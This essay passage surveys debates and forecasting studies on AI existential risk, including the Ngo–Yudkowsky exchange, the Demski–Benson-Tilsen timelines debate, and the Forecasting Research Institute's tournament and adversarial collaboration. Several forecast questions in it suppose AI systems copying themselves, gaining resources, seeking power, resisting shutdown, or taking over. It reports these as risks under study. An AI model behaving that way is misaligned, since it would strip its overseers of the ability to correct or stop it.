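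Soares proposed as a crux whether a system capable of a pivotal act would use its outputs to steer the future unless people made a significant effort to align it. Ngo accepted this for alignment research and perhaps for some other pivotal acts, but not for all of them, or necessarily most. Yudkowsky didn't say whether he accepted it. He later named a "big ol' crux" of his own, the hope that people could save the world by doing less dangerous things with an AGI. So they found, at best, part of a shared crux.

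Nobody could safely test what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about, because the test would need a system capable of a pivotal act. They did reach some smaller predictions. Ngo suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model that had learned to handle about 380 tokens of text at once and then coped with about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold increase. Ngo would have been "a little surprised", but assumed that it would happen eventually. That difference is hardly enough for a bet like the one Christiano and Yudkowsky made on the Mathematical Olympiad.

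Predictions about mathematics didn't separate their views either. Ngo expected that an AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without having goals in the world. Yudkowsky said that his view ruled out very little, and that a machine might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns. The proofs that AI produced in 2026 are therefore compatible with both views.

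By the end of the first session, Ngo had withdrawn his claim that following rules comes as naturally to a mind as pursuing goals, calling it "far too general". Neither man had changed his mind about the main question, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could summarize Ngo's position without caricaturing it. Later that month Ngo wrote up his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. It starts from the observation that machines have met several of AI's "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less generality than people had expected them to need.

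The next published conversation was partly about vocabulary. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended "recursive self-improvement" and "consequentialism" as useful abstractions that apply to the real world, while Ngo thought they were at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Without the word "consequentialism", the question is roughly whether an AI that is good at hard tasks must work by searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. That disagreement is still substantive, though hard to settle by looking only at what the AI does.

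Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any of his replies as his "main" argument, because everyone he talks to gets stuck on something different. If he is right, a crux is specific to a pair of people, much as Chalmers says verbal disputes are. Finding the crux between Yudkowsky and Ngo, then, would not show what divides Yudkowsky from LeCun.

### Two advocates on timelines, 2025

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a weeks-long written exchange between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who both want AGI research to stop. But Demski began with a 50% to 60% chance of dangerously capable AI by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current line of work would produce it by then.

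One of their arguments was about the word "AGI". Demski wanted to use it for the fairly general systems of 2025 and to call the dangerous kind "ASI", for artificial superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen called this "very very stupid", since half of what they were arguing about was whether the 2025 systems had general intelligence at all. He then used more or less Chalmers's subscript gambit, suggesting the new term "LP25", short for the learning programs of 2025. Demski accepted it and kept "ASI" for what might come later.

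Before they settled on these terms, Demski had flagged a double crux: whether "the important stuff" is adequately represented in the AI designs and training data that companies could plausibly have soon. This meant whatever lets people think up new ideas. Benson-Tilsen argued that hardly any of it is in the data, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out their false starts. Demski expected larger models and longer chains of written reasoning to pick up enough of it. The claim mattered to both of them, but they had reached Sabien's third step without finishing the second, because nobody can test the claim until somebody says what the important stuff is.

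The same thing happened with "creative". Demski thought language models were already slightly creative, and cited research in which a model that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought this showed only that a model can attach a name to an idea it already has. They didn't consider whether they meant different things by the word until their closing remarks. Demski then distinguished three senses, which would have been more useful at the start: combining known concepts, forming new ones in an unfamiliar subject, and making real innovations.

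Benson-Tilsen distrusted demands for concrete predictions, because the things people can easily test tend to be short tasks with clear feedback. But he did list some things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as the ones people invent;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the models of 2025 with 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000).

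In 2025, Demski found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. Models have since produced new, computer-checked proofs, so that weakness no longer supports long timelines. But the first prediction is about concepts, and mathematicians would have to judge whether AI's recent work contains enough good ones.

Demski ended at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen reported no change, and said he still couldn't state Demski's reasoning in a way that Demski would recognize. Demski's shift seems to have come from reading two essays on the other side and then working through the next few years step by step, rather than from the flagged crux. Companies had found a major new training method only about once every two years, so he could count on only one or two more before AI began to speed up research significantly. This process is closer to what Lewis recommends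 than to double crux.

It may also have had little to do with any method. Demski had said at the outset that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. They were decades long after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years after Kokotajlo.

The most testable crux came from a commenter who thought that language models were too bad at acting on their own to justify short timelines, since they couldn't even run a vending machine business sensibly. If models became competent at such things, the commenter would put the probability of short timelines at 75% or more. When asked what would count, the commenter said that time horizons of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its new tasks with checkable answers. That exceeds the commenter's threshold, unless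 "realistic" was meant to exclude tasks like METR's.

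## What happened when skeptics and advocates worked together for weeks?

People who try double crux usually talk for an hour or two, and few measure the results. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 11 skeptics and 11 advocates to spend eight weeks looking for cruxes together and putting numbers on the ones they found. At the start, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median advocate gave it 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

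FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced for joint work by people with competing views. In FRI's version, each side has to show that it can describe the other's position without caricature, and then the two agree in advance on what evidence would change either side's mind. The joint essay on AI 2027 came out of a similar effort, but its two sides had to agree on a text, while FRI's participants had to come up with questions.

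Adversarial collaborations rarely convert anyone, even in science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, and 24% said no one's had. Another 41% said it was complicated, for instance because the work had shown when each side's intuition holds.

### The tournament of 2022

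The project followed a much larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) describes how 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the tournament's purpose in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate policy assume these risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever state the number they are starting from.

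The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI had rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

Critics offered explanations for this. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to answer. Another critic noticed no one among them with much expertise in machine learning. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to find out whether these factors explained the result.

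### Who took part and what they did

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They picked the skeptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The advocates, whom the project called the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first members of this group.

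The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median advocate spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in a few times when the forum became combative.

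"Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that for at least a million years keeps the world's annual output below $1 trillion (roughly a hundredth of what it is now) or its population below one million. A permanent dictatorship of machines over eight billion comfortable people would not count. Both sides were therefore estimating the probability of the same narrow event, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 250, so very little of this gap can be verbal.

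Their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median advocate said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%.

Six advocates lowered their estimates over the eight weeks and none raised them, but only one of the six cited something like an argument, about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Three gave outside events as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these advocates had expected. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and so may not have become any more hopeful. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. Their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

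### How to score a crux

FRI wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030 so that people could check them. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the best, and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the risk by 2100 if the answer was yes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the project's data and code, gives the example of a skeptic with the alias Eve. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve thought this 15% likely. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, and said she would still put it at 3% if the answer were yes. Her current estimate must equal the average of her estimates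 for yes and no, weighted by how likely each answer is, so her estimate for no must also be 3%. The question scores zero for her because neither answer would change her estimate of the risk.

Now take someone who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will say 28%, and if it doesn't, 15.7%. The score is the amount by which she can expect her uncertainty to fall. For an estimate p, uncertainty is

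−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at 50% and zero when she is sure either way. With logarithms to base 10, hers is 0.2173 now, and the weighted average of the two later values is 0.2128. The difference of 0.0045 is about 2% of what she would gain from a crystal ball that told her whether the catastrophe will happen.

In this project, 2% was a high score. The invented claim in the double crux example, that AI will be able to do AI research without human help within ten years, would score about 17% for A and 43% for B. The real participants found nothing that scored nearly as high for either group as a whole.

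### What the best cruxes were

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so a row doesn't describe anyone in particular.

| By 2030 | Advocates: chance | Advocates: risk if so | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild" | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
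| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top AI systems come to need 100 times less computing within one month | 15% | 32% | 2% | 0.3% |
| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

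The highest-scoring question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The advocates would learn most if alignment researchers did, and the skeptics if superforecasters did. This is sensible, since people you trust probably won't change their minds without a good reason. But knowing that they changed their minds doesn't reveal the reason, so the other side has nothing to investigate. The median skeptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers changed theirs.

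FRI also scored how far each question could be expected to narrow the gap between a particular skeptic and a particular advocate. There were 121 such pairs, and for 49 of them the best question was the first one in the table, about testers such as METR. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the middle pair, Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (advocate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
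| Risk if the testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought "yes" was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22%. Weighting the two later gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points (21.5 in the report). So the strongest crux anyone found should close roughly 5% of the disagreement.

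Even that slightly overstates how much the question would narrow the disagreement. If the testers do find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which the testers don't find them and Yael becomes somewhat less worried. Blake's estimate hardly changes either way, so the question isn't a crux for him in the ordinary sense. Other skeptics would react more strongly, with the median skeptic's estimate rising from 0.1% to 1%.

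Some questions would push the groups further apart on average. The most divisive was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. They probably won't, in which case the median advocate's estimate would rise to 32% and the median skeptic's would stay the same.

Precise wording did not prevent verbal problems either. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resist shutdown, yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate such subgoals scored zero for the median person in each group. One advocate thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce. Another wrote that his answers depended so heavily on what counted and who was judging that they were "essentially meaningless". Rosenberg and colleagues also note that when told an AI has resisted being shut down, an advocate may picture it holding off a government while a skeptic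 may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria, so the two revise their estimates based on different events.

The numbers are also rough, since two versions of a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in separate incidents got very different answers. If this happened, the median advocate would put the risk at 37% according to the ten-minute version and 17% according to the hour-long one.

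### Why did they still disagree?

FRI tested four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea, favored by critics of the tournament, that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or didn't understand each other. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave similar lists of the best arguments for worrying, and similar lists of the best arguments against. Most people in each group were satisfied with the other group, though three advocates and one skeptic were not, and some said the other side had misunderstood them.

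The skeptics' version of the advocates' list had at least one gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that it left out the advocates' first claim, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own list began with the claim that many things would have to go wrong. The omission matters because either side would concede much of the argument by accepting the other's starting point. A person could therefore summarize every other point correctly and still miss why the other side finds its case convincing.

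Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. No single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of it. FRI didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect could be larger. Probability theory also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%.

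Two people can disagree widely about AI risk mainly because they disagree about one question. In an example from the full report, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't, but Alice thinks the explosion is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 44% likely. Learning whether it happens would resolve nearly all of their disagreement. FRI suggests that when people disagree as much as the participants did, probably no single question would help much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. The example shows that this doesn't follow. Either the participants' disagreement didn't depend on one question in this way, or they didn't find the question.

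Expectations about the longer run explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median skeptic said 90%, the median advocate 88%). But when FRI asked what year AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the median advocate said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. These skeptics resemble the people Cotra had in mind, who expect AGI fairly soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world.

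FRI also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median advocate said 40% and the median skeptic said 30%, which someone who didn't know the question would take for an advocate's answer. It is 250 times the skeptic's 0.12% for catastrophe by 2100, a difference as large as the original one between the two camps.

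Both the period and the list of outcomes had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change narrowed the gap. The change in period probably accounted for most of the narrowing, since the two sides were still far apart when FRI asked about the deaths of 60% of humanity by 2100. One skeptic, James, said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd or 23rd century.

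Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the long-run disagreement to four questions: how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. All four involve forecasts and causal claims, which Koçak and colleagues also found at the root of most conflicts between podcast guests.

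The last explanation was that the two groups see the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI, and FRI found signs of this. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the advocates started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The advocates were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

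Readers disputed that last point. One said it can't be called a difference in worldview until someone checks whether the advocates also trust such arguments on other subjects, because it might be special pleading. Another attributed it to the structure of the debate. A skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would come, which takes more steps. This second reading seems at least as plausible as FRI's. A similar project on a subject where the skeptics have to argue against precedent could test it.

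### What the failure to converge shows

The sample was small, and FRI had chosen the participants because they disagreed. The skeptics had already been through one persuasion tournament and still gave an estimate below 1%, so FRI had largely filtered out anyone who was easy to persuade. Many of the advocates studied AI risk professionally. Such people are a hard test for any method, and their stubbornness is weak evidence of how an undecided person would react to the same arguments.

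One reader went further and wrote that if an argument can't persuade a group of clever people selected for their record of good predictions, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader also thought that the advocates had more to lose by changing their minds, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas the superforecasters would lose very little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

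The superforecasters' track record is the weak point here, because they earned it on questions that typically stayed open for less than a year and were mostly about geopolitics. Rosenberg and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' accuracy would hold up over many decades, and several skeptics said the same about themselves.

The project also showed that people can disagree widely about the size of a risk without disagreeing much about what to do. Many of the skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, because both were far too high. For that person, none of the 33 questions could have been a crux about policy.

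### Who has been right so far?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
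| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts in the tournament did better on all four. The superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold was also far below Yudkowsky's figure in his bet with Christiano.

Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

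Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

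Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

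"Almost everyone" is a bit strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a different survey, in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other benchmarks, though it missed by 20 points on a computer security test. Some cautious forecasts were also right. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on growth or employment, and it hasn't.

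### Why this doesn't settle the long-run risk

FRI checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the tournament's resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of various long-run risks. Either pattern would have been some guide to the risk by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero.

One of the 33 questions in the 2023 project was whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030. The median skeptic thought this 20% likely and the median advocate 10%. The proofs of 2026 very probably count as a yes, depending on the exact criteria. But the median skeptic had said a yes would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median advocate's figure was slightly lower after a yes than after a no. An event that both groups thought unlikely seems to have happened years before the deadline, and by their own account it should barely change their estimates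 of the risk.

Fast progress is mostly evidence about the first of the four long-run disagreements, how soon AI will far surpass people. It should worry skeptics who were calm mainly because they thought this would not happen by 2100. It is much weaker evidence about what goals such systems will have, whether they could kill everyone, or how well governments will respond.

We also learn little from the absence of a catastrophe so far. If an advocate's 20% risk were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a catastrophe would be about 99%. A skeptic would have said almost 100%, so both expected what we have seen.

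### A public event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a much shorter exchange than the eight-week project, a single evening at Harvard in March 2026. Listeners answered the same survey before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions, all about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers the study could match, the median estimate of the risk after the event was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority.

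A high figure after an event doesn't show that the event persuaded anybody. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title may well arrive worried, and are probably more open to its argument than superforecasters who have already rejected it. Even if some attendees changed their minds, one survey before the event and one after can't show how long the effect lasts.

The 70% from the Harvard survey isn't comparable with the 20% that FRI's advocates ended on, because it covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction and assumes that AI development goes ahead unimpeded. FRI's participants estimated what would actually happen, including anything governments might do to prevent a catastrophe, and the prospect of such action had led three of the advocates to lower their numbers.
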